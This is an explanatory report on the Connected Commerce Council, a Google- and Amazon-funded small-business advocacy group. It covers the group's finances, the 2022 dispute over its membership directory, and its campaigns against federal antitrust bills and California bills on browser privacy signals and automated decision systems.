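# The Connected Commerce Council and its campaigns on AI and digital regulation

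## Who runs the Connected Commerce Council and who pays for it

The Connected Commerce Council (3C) is a nonprofit in Washington, D.C., that takes part in policy debates on behalf of small businesses that depend on digital tools such as online marketplaces, targeted advertising and, more recently, AI software. Large technology companies, chiefly Google and Amazon, have funded it. Since 2018 it has opposed antitrust bills and lawsuits against the largest platforms, state privacy laws and state rules on automated decisions, and it now wants one federal AI law instead of many state laws. Critics call 3C astroturf, which Fortune (2016) describes as a corporate publicity campaign disguised as a grass-roots one. 3C says it defends the platforms because its members need them.

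3C registered in Washington on 30 May 2018, according to city records cited in the Tech Transparency Project's *Big Tech's Go-To Defense* (2021). For tax purposes it is a business league, the same category as a chamber of commerce. On its *Benefits* page, 3C offers members training videos, local workshops, events and news of legislation that may affect them. On its sign-up page, *Your voice matters. Join our network*, 3C puts politics first. It says owners join "to fight against over-regulation" and mentions its work with Amazon sellers in particular. In a July 2020 letter to the House antitrust subcommittee, 3C claimed more than 10,000 members, and by January 2022 it was issuing statements on behalf of 15,000. A few weeks later, reporters began calling the businesses on its list.

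Membership is free and doesn't include a vote. 3C reported no income from dues in its tax return for the year to March 2022, reproduced on the data site Intellispect. In its return for the year to March 2025, available on a similar site, Siviq, 3C answered "no" when asked whether it has members and whether members elect the board. This doesn't contradict the sign-up page, because "member" on the tax form means only someone with a legal right to take part in governance or share in the assets. The businesses on 3C's list therefore have no formal control over the positions it takes in their name.

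### Leadership

Jake Ward founded 3C, was its first president and remains its chairman. From 2011 to 2017 he led the Application Developers Alliance, a trade group he co-founded, whose members included Google and later Facebook. In November 2018, a few months after 3C opened, Ward incorporated a second nonprofit, the Data Catalyst Institute, to work on privacy policy. The Tech Transparency Project found that 3C, Facebook and Google funded the institute and that it shared 3C's address in a co-working building.

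Rob Retzlaff, the executive director, is now 3C's public spokesman. He came from an insurance brokerage in Los Angeles and, according to his 3C biography, is in charge of administration, programmes and outreach. The biography doesn't include a start date, but 3C first listed him among its officers, as executive director, in its return for the year to March 2021, so he most likely took the post between April 2020 and March 2021. By January 2022 he was speaking for 3C against the American Innovation and Choice Online Act, a Senate bill to stop the largest platforms from favouring their own products. 3C has since issued its statements on court cases, privacy and AI under his name.

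Apart from Ward, the directors on 3C's team page come from small firms or firms that serve them. Stella Crewse runs a plumbing company near Kansas City, Mimi Striplin makes jewellery in Charleston, and Andreea Matei, the treasurer, runs a publicity business. Salil Gandhi founded a marketing firm for health professionals, and Marlene Romo Flores is marketing director of a salon chain and a former member of Facebook's small-business council. 3C has a separate Small Business Advisory Board.

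3C's team page lists six people, including Retzlaff, but the group reported only one employee in its 2025 return, so most of the others are presumably contractors. One of the six, Rob Ellsworth, is 3C's vice president of government affairs. He also signed The Majority Group's *Lobbying Registration* for 3C, effective 18 December 2018, and the firm still listed him as a lobbyist for 3C in 2024.

### The funders and the accounts

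In 2018 and 2019, Google, Amazon, Facebook and the payments firm Square made up what 3C called its Partner Council. 3C described their contribution as "general support" for its programmes. In June 2020, Google confirmed to the Washington Post that it backed 3C, while Amazon and Facebook declined to comment. The Daily Herald ran the Post's report as *Amazon, Facebook and Google turn to deep network of political allies*.

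Two of the four companies had left by the spring of 2022. EcomCrew's *Amazon- and Google-Funded "Grassroots" Activist Group*, a trade blog's retelling of a CNBC report, says that 3C removed Block (Square's new name) from its website because it was no longer an active partner, and that Facebook had gone too. On 30 March 2022, Fight for the Future (2022), a digital-rights group, wrote that a 3C spokesperson had confirmed to reporters that Amazon and Google were its "sole" financial support. The reporting came from Politico and CNBC. Fight for the Future was campaigning for the antitrust bills that 3C opposed, so this is an opponent's summary, but it attributes the admission to 3C itself and not to either company.

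It is harder to establish who pays in 2026. 3C's website still had a section for partners in September, which suggests that corporate backing continues. The public copy of its tax returns shows the word "restricted" instead of each contributor's name, address and amount, and the law does not require the companies to disclose what they give to such groups. Google's and Amazon's shares of the funding, and any conditions attached to the money, are therefore not public.

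The totals are. ProPublica's *Connected Commerce Council* page collects the figures from 3C's annual tax returns, on Form 990:

| Year to March | Revenue ($m) | Spending ($m) |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 1.65 | 0.79 |
| 2020 | 1.38 | 2.52 |
| 2021 | 6.32 | 3.44 |
| 2022 | 10.09 | 7.53 |
| 2023 | 4.05 | 7.17 |
| 2024 | 5.26 | 4.59 |
| 2025 | 3.39 | 5.20 |

That comes to about $32 million in seven years, and contributions made up at least 98.5% of revenue every year. Revenue peaked during the fight over the American Innovation and Choice Online Act, which the Senate Judiciary Committee passed in January 2022. In that financial year 3C spent $1.0 million on advertising and paid $2.8 million to one research contractor. Revenue fell by 60% the next year. The timing suggests that the funders were paying for a political campaign more than for training workshops, but the programme descriptions in 3C's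 returns are too vague to confirm this.

3C spends most of its money on outside firms. Of the $5.2 million it spent in the year to March 2025, $2.9 million went to RXN Group for marketing and communications. Another $572,897 went to Forward Strategies for "strategic support". 3C disclosed that payment as a transaction with an interested party and listed the relationship as "director", without naming the person. 3C reported that it has no written conflict-of-interest policy, though it asks staff and directors at meetings to declare any conflicts.

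Federal lobbying takes a smaller part of the budget. The Majority Group (2024) reported $150,000 in income from 3C for April to June of that year, which is consistent with the $605,909 that 3C reported paying the firm over the year to March 2025. Legis1, a service that tracks Congress, puts the figure for the last quarter of 2025 at $205,000 and the total through the Majority Group since January 2019 at $4.3 million over 30 filings. It also lists $500,000 through Miller Strategies and $120,000 through a third firm, Subject Matter. These are Legis1's sums rather than official totals, though the $4.3 million is at least plausible, since it averages about $143,000 a filing. The Majority Group brought in Miller Strategies on 3C's behalf, and ProPublica's *Lobbying by The Majority Group on behalf of Connected Commerce Council* includes the American Innovation and Choice Online Act among the bills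 lobbied on.

3C's payments to the Majority Group in 2024–25 were under 12% of its spending. Even if all of that money paid for lobbying, the federal lobbying database would leave out most of what 3C does.

### The charge that 3C is a front

*Plumbers, Pub-Keepers and Notaries*, a July 2019 report by the Tech Transparency Project, described 3C as "little more than a front for the technology platforms". The project is part of the Campaign for Accountability, a watchdog group. In its first year, 3C met more than 50 members of Congress, filed at least seven comments with regulators and sent at least two witnesses to testify. The report offered three main pieces of evidence about who was behind this work.

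The investigators found that at least six of 3C's key staff and consultants had worked for Google, Amazon or trade groups that the two companies funded. They also looked at the hidden data in a comment that 3C had filed with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in August 2018, which quoted unnamed small businesses praising Facebook and Amazon. The file's listed author was Jonathan Potter, a communications strategist who had launched the Application Developers Alliance with Ward. A former Google employee had publicly thanked Potter for working "closely with us at Google on many projects". In June 2019, 3C sent the House antitrust subcommittee a study on the value of digital tools, which it said it had conducted with the consultancy Deloitte. The study appears to have been a 2018 Deloitte report that Google commissioned.

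These findings vary in strength. Trade associations routinely hire people from the industries they deal with, so the staff histories alone prove little. The metadata identify who drafted the comment, but Potter's long acquaintance with Ward could explain that even if Google gave no instructions. The Deloitte study is the most damaging finding, if the project identified it correctly, because lawmakers received a funder's research as though it were a small-business group's own.

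The watchdog Campaign for Accountability also has a disclosure problem. Its director said in *CfA Releases New Report* (2019) that Big Tech had "manufactured David to vouch for Goliath", but a year later the group would not fully identify its own backers to the Post. It had previously courted Google's critics, including Oracle, while saying it took no corporate contributions. This is a reason to check the group's inferences, but it doesn't cast doubt on the documents.

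In the Daily Herald report, Ward replied, "We are not, and will not work for, Big Tech." He said he had set out to connect small firms with larger ones and that politics had intruded "pretty quickly". He said that if he ended up defending Amazon, Facebook and Google, it was because that was better for the businesses 3C represents.

He had explained the reasoning behind this to the House Small Business Committee in November 2019. In *Testimony of Jake Ward*, Ward (2019) argued that small firms get cheap advertising, storage and sales tools because the platforms are large enough to invest heavily and keep prices low. If the platforms were broken up, he said, each piece would have to earn its own profit or pay the others for data, so free tools would disappear and prices would rise. He added that supermarkets and department stores had sold their own brands in competition with their suppliers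 for a century before Amazon did. This is a serious economic argument, and a business owner could hold it without receiving any money from Google. But in the written testimony Ward praises Google, Facebook and Amazon by name and never mentions that they supported 3C. David Espinoza, a bootmaker in Phoenix and a 3C member, told the Post that he hadn't known about Google's relationship with the group.

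The lobbying filings are consistent with Ward's claim of independence but are weak evidence for it. A lobbying firm must name any outside organization that contributes more than $5,000 a quarter to the lobbying and takes part in or supervises it. The Majority Group named none in its registration or in its report for the second quarter of 2024. It would not have to name a company that gave 3C money but left the lobbying to 3C.

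### Funders' interests and sellers' interests

Ward's defence rests on the idea that the platforms and their small customers want the same things. 3C's recent press releases on antitrust cases reflect this view. On 2 September 2025, Retzlaff responded to the remedies a federal judge had imposed on Google over its search business. On 22 September, before the trial on remedies for Google's advertising technology, he expressed concern about a Justice Department proposal that 3C called "radical". On 19 November, he praised a ruling that rejected the FTC's monopoly case against Meta, Facebook's parent, as a victory for "millions of small businesses".

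Google had an obvious stake in two of these cases. In the third, 3C supported Meta even though Facebook had left the partner list by 2022, which could show that 3C believes what it says about integrated platforms, regardless of who funds it. Its support would also suit Google and Amazon, which face monopoly cases of their own and gain when courts reject the government's theories. 3C's statements are consistent with both explanations. They omit that small businesses disagree on the question. Merchant groups formed a national coalition in 2021 to press for tougher antitrust law against Amazon, and small publishers, who sell advertising space through Google's systems, might do better with more buyers competing for it. 3C and Google have also taken the same side on privacy. In September 2025, 3C asked California's governor to veto a browser privacy bill. The Markup's *Google wasn't against this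 privacy bill officially* (2025) reported that Google had quietly organised business owners against the bill.

In Texas the sellers' own interest is much clearer. Amazon, eBay and Etsy charge sellers commissions and other fees, and the state's previous comptroller, its chief tax officer, had classed some of the services behind those fees as taxable data processing, so sales tax applied to 80% of the charge. 3C's *Texas Small Businesses Celebrate the End of Tax on Online Marketplace Fees* (2026) gives the example of a seller who pays $10,000 a month in such fees. At the top combined rate of 8.25%, the tax is $660 a month, or nearly $8,000 a year. Mohamad Sam, who sells sustainable products from Houston, said the tax hurt his ability to compete with sellers in other states.

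3C brought business owners to Austin in early September 2026 for a private meeting with the new comptroller, Don Huffines. On 30 September he ordered his office to amend the rule and remove marketplace fees from the taxable category. "This is exactly why small business voices need to be part of policy decisions," Retzlaff said. This account of the campaign comes from 3C, but sellers benefit from the change regardless of who organised the meeting.

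Amazon also gained, because the tax had made its marketplace more expensive to use. In the example, the seller pays $7,920 a year to the state and $120,000 to the marketplaces. 3C fought the tax but did not object to the marketplaces' charges. When the FTC accused Amazon of forcing sellers to use its in-house services at the expense of outside suppliers, 3C called the claim a myth, although the complaint directly concerned what sellers pay.

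## How 3C gathers small-business support

The owners who met the comptroller during the Texas tax campaign had an obvious grievance and went to Austin to explain it. 3C also gathers support in bulk through membership lists and ready-made letters, which makes it harder to tell what each business agreed to. Reporters have looked closely at two such campaigns, one in 2022 over the American Innovation and Choice Online Act and one in 2025 over AB 566, a California bill on browser privacy settings.

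3C has combined training with lobbying from the start. In September 2018 it announced Skills Connect, a series of workshops on digital tools, and said it also wanted to help the FTC understand their value to small firms. The FTC was then starting hearings on competition in the tech industry. At a 2019 workshop, a lobbyist from one of Google's outside firms joined the session on California's privacy law. The Tech Transparency Project described these events and 3C's letter campaigns in July 2021, under the heading "Working the Refs". In 2020 3C gave owners text for letters warning their governors that regulation would slow the recovery from the pandemic, and claimed that more than 3,700 businesses took part. In 2021 it announced a letter to Congress against the antitrust bills from more than 6,000 "small businesses and their supporters", so the number of businesses is unknown. 3C had sought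 signers through Facebook ads, including one with Xi Jinping and the Chinese flag in the background.

The same investigators noticed how often Morgan Miller Plumbing appeared in campaigns. Stella Crewse, the 3C director who runs the company, wrote to a newspaper against limits on data collection and criticised Missouri's attorney general for joining the antitrust case against Google. Jeff Morgan, the founder, appeared in Facebook's publicity against an iPhone privacy change. Google and 3C featured the company in a report on how digital tools had helped small firms through the pandemic. Lobby groups commonly reuse their most willing members, and Crewse may well believe in all these positions, but the repeated appearances show support from only one company.

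### The 2022 member directory

In early 2022, 3C listed about 5,000 small businesses as members in a public directory on its website. It was then lobbying hard against the American Innovation and Choice Online Act. In *DC Insiders Klobuchar and Grassley Will Hurt U.S. Small Businesses*, which 3C issued on 12 January 2022, Retzlaff claimed that millions of small firms had embraced the tech companies' products and that the bill's sponsors weren't paying enough attention. 3C also arranged dozens of meetings between business owners and their representatives in Congress.

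In late February a Politico reporter began contacting businesses in the directory. Of the 70 contacted, 61 said they were not members, according to Politico's *Group backed by tech giants claims thousands of members*, and nearly all said they had never heard of 3C. "They can't speak for me," said Susan Kadar, who owns a computer business in Wilmington, North Carolina. Kris Naidu, whose Seattle software company competes with Google and Facebook, didn't remember signing up for anything.

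CNBC published its own investigation on 30 March 2022, under a headline that began *How Google and Amazon bankrolled a 'grassroots' activist group*. CNBC found a blacksmith, Clay Montgomery, whose shop 3C listed as a member. According to BizFocusHub's *A grassroots activist group of small business owners was bankrolled by Google*, Montgomery told CNBC that he had never heard of 3C and would never join a tech lobbying group in Washington.

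In Politico's sample of 70 businesses, 87% denied belonging to 3C, but the article doesn't explain how the reporter chose them, so the percentage may not hold for the whole directory. Fight for the Future, which was campaigning for the bill, wrote that the reporter had called almost 200 businesses. If so, the 70 may be the ones that answered. Even if all the others were willing members, which is unlikely, about 30% of the businesses called would still have denied belonging.

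Retzlaff told Politico that owners got onto the list by filling in an online form to get a free business tool, a place at an event or help with a Facebook advertising campaign. The form asked for a name, a business and contact details. The terms and conditions at the bottom stated that 3C would use the name in a membership directory, and submitting the form made the owner a member.

Katherine Watier Ong, who owns a digital marketing company in McLean, Virginia, had filled in one of these forms for what looked like a webinar. She admitted reading it quickly. She thought that Google and Facebook "should be reined in", so 3C was listing her as a member while lobbying against her view.

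### Retzlaff's defence

Retzlaff said that every business in the directory had signed up for at least one event, email list or other service and had agreed to the terms, but he didn't claim that they all knew who 3C was. Membership was free and "the barrier is very low", he said. People sign up for free resources all the time, and most of those who didn't recognise 3C's name had probably joined through campaigns in 2019 and 2020. He said 3C had taken the directory down to update it, because it left out businesses that had joined since the start of the pandemic, and that 3C now had about 16,000 members. He added that the tech companies' money paid for new courses, research and workshops.

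In a later email, he asked the reporter to consider whether, without organisations like 3C, anyone in Congress would be asking small businesses how the antitrust bills would affect them.

This is a reasonable answer to the charge that 3C made up its members. An owner could fill in a form in 2019 and forget it three years later, so both Retzlaff and the 61 businesses could be telling the truth. It is a poor answer to Watier Ong, because an owner can agree to appear in a directory without opposing a Senate bill. Retzlaff's explanation for the missing names also implies that membership more than tripled in about two years, if the directory of about 5,000 was complete when the pandemic began.

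His question about Congress has some merit, since running a small business leaves little time for lobbying and someone has to pay for the flights. But Congress was already hearing from other small-business groups. In April 2022, Small Business Rising, Main Street Alliance and Small Business Majority endorsed a day of action in support of the bill.

3C's spokesperson also put Politico in touch with active members who knew where 3C's money came from. Frankie DiCarlantonio, who owns a restaurant group in Steubenville, Ohio, had joined for a 2019 lobbying trip to Washington to warn against tech regulation. He understood that 3C was an "outlet" for Amazon and Google to represent small users of their platforms. Alan Meyer, who sells kettle corn in Paxton, Illinois, went on the same trip. He had doubts about Google and was sorry that the two companies funded 3C, but said that small businesses could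 not pay for the advocacy themselves. Some owners therefore took part knowingly, but 3C chose these members, so their accounts don't indicate how many others felt the same way.

3C commissioned or ran a survey between 29 March and 6 April 2022, with a sample of 1,000. According to 3C's *Breaking Integrated Digital Tools and Services Hurts Small Businesses* (2022), 62% opposed a ban on AmazonBasics products in Amazon's marketplace and 15% supported it, while 54% opposed forcing Google to break apart its advertising and measurement tools and 23% supported it. These questions were about bans and break-ups, but the Senate bill was meant to stop platforms from favouring their own products over those of rivals. Someone could oppose a ban on AmazonBasics and still want Amazon to rank it fairly. Small Business Majority's *Small businesses seek a level playing field and chance to compete fairly* (2022),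 a poll of 500 small businesses, needs the same caution because it came from a group on the other side.

### The bill returns in 2026

The antitrust bill died in that Congress, but it came back on 10 June 2026 as S. 4746. Chuck Grassley, the Republican chairman of the Judiciary Committee, introduced it with five other senators, who are named in the official record of the *American Innovation and Choice Online Act* (2026). The bill covers only platforms that have at least $175 billion in average annual revenue and reach at least 34% of American subscriber households or monthly users over 12. It would bar them from unfairly favouring their own products, using a seller's private data to copy its goods, or stopping businesses from moving their data elsewhere, according to the sponsors' summary from Grassley's office, *The American Innovation and Choice Online Act (AICOA)*. The Justice Department,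 the FTC and state attorneys general would enforce the rules, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley, Klobuchar Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Lower Prices*.

3C responded the same day. In *3C Expresses Disappointment at AICOA's Reintroduction* (2026), Retzlaff noted that the bill had fewer cosponsors than before and said that "dismantling integrated tools and services" would raise prices. He called on Congress to abandon it for a third time. Dismantling isn't on the sponsors' list. Retzlaff could argue that a company afraid of being sued for favouritism would separate its products anyway, but he didn't do so in the statement. He also gave no membership figure and quoted no business owner.

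### From AB 3048 to AB 566

Google had also emailed small businesses during the 2022 antitrust fight, as Near Media's *Google Astroturfing, Amazon Threatens SMBs, Privacy Not Personalization* pointed out at the time. In California, Google and 3C used similar methods against two bills by Josh Lowenthal, a Democratic state Assembly member. Californians already had the right to tell a business not to sell or share their personal information. Lowenthal wanted browsers to include an opt-out signal, a setting that automatically sends this instruction to every website.

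His first attempt, AB 3048 in 2024, also covered phone operating systems. 3C posted a letter online for owners to sign, *Tell Governor Newsom to Veto AB 3048*. They could add their names and addresses but not change the text, which 3C had written in their voice ("We work hard every day"). Neither the letter nor the introduction mentioned Google or Amazon. Someone with an account at RXN Group, 3C's main marketing contractor, had created the form. Meanwhile, Google emailed businesses that had taken part in its free training programme, Grow with Google. One recipient was Bianca Blomquist, the California director of Small Business Majority. She told The Markup, which investigated the campaign with its parent newsroom CalMatters, that Google was "leveraging" data from its partners for advocacy.

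Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed AB 3048. The Markup credited Google's tactic with blocking the bill, but that is hard to establish. In his veto message, Newsom objected to regulating phone operating systems before their developers had worked out a design. The big advertising associations had also asked for a veto, according to MediaPost's *Ad Industry Seeks Veto Of California Bill Mandating Browser-Based Opt-Out Signals*.

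Lowenthal introduced a nearly identical bill, AB 566, in February 2025. By its first hearing on 1 April, the committee's analysis, *AB 566 (Lowenthal)* (2025), listed 3C among the opponents. Three days later, according to PPC Land's *Google's anti-privacy push sparks backlash among advertisers*, Google sent another email to small-business owners. Google warned them that the bill relied on "new and untested technology" and would make them waste money on advertising to people who lived far away or didn't want their products. It asked them to sign a petition, again with a fixed text. The petition was in 3C's name, not Google's, and MarTech's *Marketers push back on Google's attempt to derail California privacy bill* reported that 3C didn't disclose its funding in the outreach.

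Some recipients were advertising professionals, and they objected in public. Navah Hopkins, who works for the advertising software company Optmyzr, refused to sign and urged others to support the bill. Search Engine Land's *Google's anti-privacy bill push sparks outrage among advertisers* covered the dispute that April. Lowenthal still knew nothing about the email when a Markup reporter asked him about it months later. He said his office had received no signatures and had not heard from small-business owners. Perhaps few people signed, or 3C sent the petition to someone else. Google didn't reply to The Markup. 3C's spokeswoman, Jennifer Hodgkins, declined to answer its questions but said owners were "deeply concerned" about the bill's effect on their advertising.

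Google never took a public position on AB 566, but it disclosed nearly $700,000 in state lobbying that year on a list of bills that included AB 566. It reported paying almost $100,000 to the California Chamber of Commerce, which led the opposition, and $2,500 to TechNet, a trade group that also opposed the bill. It reported nothing for lobbying by 3C, so the state's lobbying records showed part of Google's role but not its connection to the petition.

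3C made its own case against the bill openly. That spring Retzlaff wrote to legislators that it was a "sweeping experiment" that put small businesses at risk. On 20 August 3C held an online press conference with two California business owners, who also spoke against AB 1018, on automated decisions, and AB 446, on pricing. In 3C's *California Small Business Owners Sound Alarm on Harmful Tech Policy Proposals* (2025), Jerick Sobie of Lucky Feet Shoes said he could not afford traditional advertising and needed personalised ads to compete. Michelle Mak, who sells baby products, worried that customers who were only tired of her weekly emails would also lose her discounts.

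Lowenthal had already dropped phone operating systems from the bill in June. The California State Assembly's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025) describes further changes the Senate made on 5 September. They delayed the start to 1 January 2027, removed browser engines (the software inside a browser that displays pages), and protected browser makers from liability when a website ignores the signal. When The Markup asked who had wanted the new language, Lowenthal mentioned only "colleagues and stakeholders". The liability clause protects Google, Apple and Microsoft and leaves the website responsible, while a small retailer gained only the delay.

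The Senate passed AB 566 by 31 votes to 7, and the Assembly approved the final version by 57 to 3. On 30 September Retzlaff asked Newsom for another veto. Newsom signed the bill on 8 October 2025 (legislative history in CalMatters, *AB 566*, 2025; EPIC, *California Enacts Privacy Law Allowing Residents to Protect Their Personal Data Online*, 2025).

### Would small firms lose customers and advertising?

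In his letter to the governor, *Request to Veto AB 566 (Lowenthal) California Consumer Privacy Act of 2018* (2025), Retzlaff predicted that the opt-out would block small businesses' websites from collecting the data they need to serve customers, such as past purchases. He also expected advertising to become more expensive and less effective.

The prediction about customer data misdescribes the signal, which tells a business not to sell or share personal information. A shop that receives it can still record what a customer bought. Mak's example also misdescribes the signal, because unsubscribing from a newsletter is a different choice from opting out of data sales. California put the duty to obey the signal in its regulations in 2020, before AB 566, and the state's attorney general enforced it against the cosmetics chain Sephora in 2022. AB 566 adds a requirement that browser makers offer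 the signal. The makers of Chrome, Edge and Safari, which together have over 90% of the desktop market, had declined to do so, according to the California privacy agency that sponsored the bill. For shops, the law will change how many visitors can easily send the signal.

3C has a better case on advertising. Under the state regulation, reproduced in Prighter's *Opt-out Preference Signals*, a business that shares a visitor's browser data for advertising based on activity across different sites must stop when it receives the signal. If someone with the signal turned on looks at a pair of shoes on Sobie's website and leaves, Sobie may no longer be able to share that visit with an advertising company so that it can show them the shoes elsewhere. With enough such visitors, finding customers could cost him more.

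Retzlaff undercut this argument in the same letter by writing that advertising platforms use "non-personally identifiable data". The opt-out covers only personal information, though California's broad definition includes browsing history, IP addresses and online identifiers. If the ads used only data outside that definition, AB 566 would not affect them.

Nobody has a reliable estimate of the bill's cost to small businesses. CalChamber's *New Report* (2025) announced a study by Capitol Matrix Consulting that found a serious threat to them and predicted that advertising spending would fall by $3.6 billion if 25% of users opted out. Consumer Reports' *California Business Groups (Still) Want It To Be Hard* objected that the study gave no time period, didn't disclose its main assumptions and ignored other kinds of advertising, such as ads matched to the content of a page. It added that between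 65% and 93% of iPhone users had blocked tracking when Apple gave them the choice, and the app market had survived. But Consumer Reports supported the bill, and the app market's survival doesn't show how much small advertisers lost. Better evidence won't be available until after the law takes effect in January 2027.

Firefox, Brave and DuckDuckGo already offered the signal, contrary to the objection that the technology was untested. By 2026 at least a dozen states required businesses to honour it, according to a memo by the California Privacy Protection Agency (2026). Customers who opted out could also opt back in, although the owners at 3C's press conference argued that they never could. According to a fact sheet from the agency, a business may, within limits, tell customers when the signal conflicts with their settings on its site and ask for their consent. Until they give it, the signal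 overrides the earlier setting, as 3C had correctly warned in 2024.

### Consent, disclosure and real agreement

Signing the California petition showed clearer consent than being listed in the directory, because signers could see which bill they were opposing, whereas Watier Ong thought she was registering for a webinar. But 3C and Google gave the signers only one side of the argument, and Blomquist told The Markup that owners often sign on to support or oppose legislation without understanding what it does.

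In 2022, 3C named Google and Amazon as partners on its website, but that didn't help owners who didn't know they belonged to 3C. In 2025, owners knew that Google was asking for their signatures because the email came from Google, but a legislator who received the petition would have seen only 3C's name. Naming the funder on the petition would have given legislators this information at no cost.

Neither campaign measured how many small businesses agreed with 3C. Politico asked owners whether they were members, not what they thought of the bill, and some of the 61 may have opposed the bill. Techdirt's *Amazon, Google Busted Faking Small Business Opposition To Antitrust Reform* called the episode classic astroturfing but conceded that some small firms had real worries about overly broad antitrust laws. The California campaign doesn't even have a count of signatures. The most convincing support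 came from people like Meyer, who knew about the money and disliked it but still took part.

3C still recruits through free training, though it is now more open about the politics. On 21 October 2026 it invited Chicago business owners to an AI workshop and a discussion, where three of them described their dealings with lawmakers and encouraged others to do the same. Retzlaff said afterwards that small businesses "shouldn't be an afterthought in debates over AI". 3C's account of the evening, *3C Brings Chicago Small Businesses Together for AI Workshop and Advocacy Conversation* (2026), doesn't mention who funds the group.

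## State bills on automated decisions and data-based pricing

The owners at 3C's August 2025 press conference opposed two California bills besides AB 566. AB 1018 would have regulated automated decision systems, which are software that makes or helps make decisions about people. AB 446 would have restricted the use of personal data to set prices. 3C said both bills would take useful tools away from small businesses.

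### What AB 1018 required

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a Democratic Assembly member, introduced AB 1018 in February 2025. The 10 April version, the California Legislature's *Automated decision systems* (2025), covered decisions that materially affect the cost, terms, quality or accessibility of anything in 16 categories, including jobs, housing, education, health care, loans, insurance and government benefits. Employment decisions included work schedules as well as hiring and firing, so the bill might have covered a café's shift-planning software. It excluded spam filters, calculators and databases.

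The bill divided the duties between developers, who build a system, and deployers, who use it on applicants, customers or staff. A developer had to evaluate each system's accuracy every year and document whether it was likely to affect groups such as women or ethnic minorities differently. The developer also had to hire an outside auditor to check its compliance, and give the evaluation results to businesses that bought the system. A deployer had to tell people before using the system, let them opt out, and explain the system's part in the outcome within five days. People could then correct wrong information and appeal. If the system affected 6,000 or more people in three years, the deployer also had to pay for an outside audit before 2030 and every three years after.

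The bill exempted few systems. It did not cover those used only for cybersecurity or for operating aircraft, and using a credit score did not by itself trigger any duties. Financial firms could refuse opt-outs, and deployers didn't have to give notices in a medical emergency. Small businesses had no exemption, although most would have fallen below the audit threshold. Public prosecutors and state agencies could seek penalties of up to $25,000 per violation.

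Most of this disappeared over the next 16 months:

| Version | Developers' duties | Deployers' duties | Outside audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Yearly evaluation | Individual notice, opt-out, correction, appeal | Developers, and deployers at 6,000 people in three years |
| After July 2025 hearing | Evaluation at most once a year | General notice, correction, appeal; no opt-out | Developers only, from 2030 |
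| September 2025 | Yearly impact assessment; generative AI exempt | Notices, correction, appeal | Developers only |
| August 2026 | Instructions and technical information | General notice; explanation, correction and appeal after an adverse outcome | None |

### 3C's letters and the price of AI tools

In June 2025, 3C sent the Senate Judiciary Committee a letter from 12 California business owners opposing AB 1018. Its letter of 25 August 2025 to the Appropriations Committee had 21 signatories, the original 12 and nine others, including a café in Bakersfield and a historic railroad foundation in Ione. The text was the same, although Bauer-Kahan had agreed in July to drop audits for deployers. Both subject lines described AB 1018 as a bill about a "preference signal", which was the topic of AB 566, so 3C had probably reused a template. 3C's *Small Business Owners Fight Back Against Heavy-Handed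 Digital Mandates* (2025) claimed that more than 500 owners were speaking out against the two bills, but gave no separate figure for each.

The signatories argued that AB 1018 would impose costs on the companies that make AI tools, that those companies would raise their prices, and that small businesses would fall further behind larger ones. At the press conference, Sobie, the shoe retailer, warned that he might have to stop using AI tools altogether.

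As it stood in August 2025, the bill imposed real costs on developers, but only for systems used in the listed decisions. Software that writes advertisements or tracks stock doesn't normally decide whether someone gets a job or a loan, and the signatories didn't name any tool they expected to lose. But they had reason to worry about the bill's breadth. One of the 16 categories was places of public accommodation, a legal term that includes shops and restaurants, so software that gave customers different terms might have counted. The State Water Board complained that the definition could even cover Excel workbooks, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *Automated decision systems* (2025).

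Developers could plausibly have passed on their costs too. The Senate's fiscal analysis considered the same possibility for counties that buy these systems, but nobody estimated the effect on the price of a small-business tool. The analysis's estimates are for public bodies, such as $42 million in one-time costs and about $24 million a year for the health system of the University of California, which opposed the bill. CalMatters (2025) pointed out that California's technology department had found no high-risk automated systems in use at state agencies, which is hard to reconcile with forecasts of enormous compliance costs. For private developers, much of the cost of an evaluation doesn't depend on how many customers a tool has, so a company like Google could spread it over many customers, while a small developer might have to raise its prices noticeably.

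The last step in the argument, from higher prices to lost access, has the least support because it depends on the size of the increase, and 3C gave no figure. Larger competitors would also have paid more for the same tools, though they could have absorbed the cost more easily.

3C's letters left out a more direct problem for small firms, which would have had to send notices and handle appeals themselves. In June 2025, a business coalition led by CalChamber (2025) asked legislators to exempt companies with 100 employees or fewer, but 3C's signatories asked only for a vote against the bill. An exemption would have protected nearly all small businesses from the deployers' duties, whereas defeating the bill also spared developers, including 3C's funders. This doesn't prove that the funders chose the argument, since owners would also benefit from cheaper tools.

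Sobie complained that California was investing in AI for government while holding small businesses to "a higher, more expensive standard". The bill's text contradicts this, since AB 1018 also applied to state and local agencies.

### The case for the bill

The Service Employees International Union's California branch and the advocacy group TechEquity Action sponsored AB 1018. They cited lending models that were twice as likely to reject Black applicants as white applicants with the same financial profile, and health-care software that underestimated Black patients' needs. People often don't know that software was used in a decision about them, so they can't challenge it.

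The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Automated decision systems* (2025) cited an experimental recruiting tool built by Amazon, one of 3C's funders, that scored applicants from one to five stars. By 2015 Amazon had found that the tool was biased against women applying for technical jobs, because it had learned from ten years of résumés that came mostly from men. A plumber or shoe shop that bought such a tool would be unlikely to discover the bias on its own. The developer's test results could therefore have helped small employers, who are already liable for discriminatory hiring. But the developer's main duty was to measure and disclose a disparity, so the benefit would have depended on what buyers did with the results.

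### How AB 1018 failed

The Assembly passed AB 1018 by 50 votes to 16 in June 2025. Two Senate committees also approved it, but Senator Scott Wiener had it moved to the inactive file in September, according to the bill history in FastDemocracy's *Automated decision systems* (2026). It returned to the Senate floor on 21 August 2026 in a much weaker form.

By 28 August the bill covered only seven kinds of decisions, according to GovBuddy's *AB 1018* (2026). It mainly required developers to keep records and give buyers instructions and technical information. Deployers could post a general notice on their websites and had to give an individual explanation only after an adverse outcome, such as a rejected application. The bill explicitly excluded spreadsheets. By then, little in the bill still supported 3C's argument about tool prices.

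Business groups still had objections. In *Automated decision systems legislation reactivated after spending the 2025 session* (2026), the Orange County Business Council acknowledged "meaningful improvements" but worried about legal risk for small and midsize firms. In its *Floor Alert* (2026), CalChamber listed the costs that remained for deployers, including staff training, IT system changes and an appeals process, and complained that the bill still wasn't limited to larger businesses. CalChamber made a better small-business argument than 3C did in its letters.

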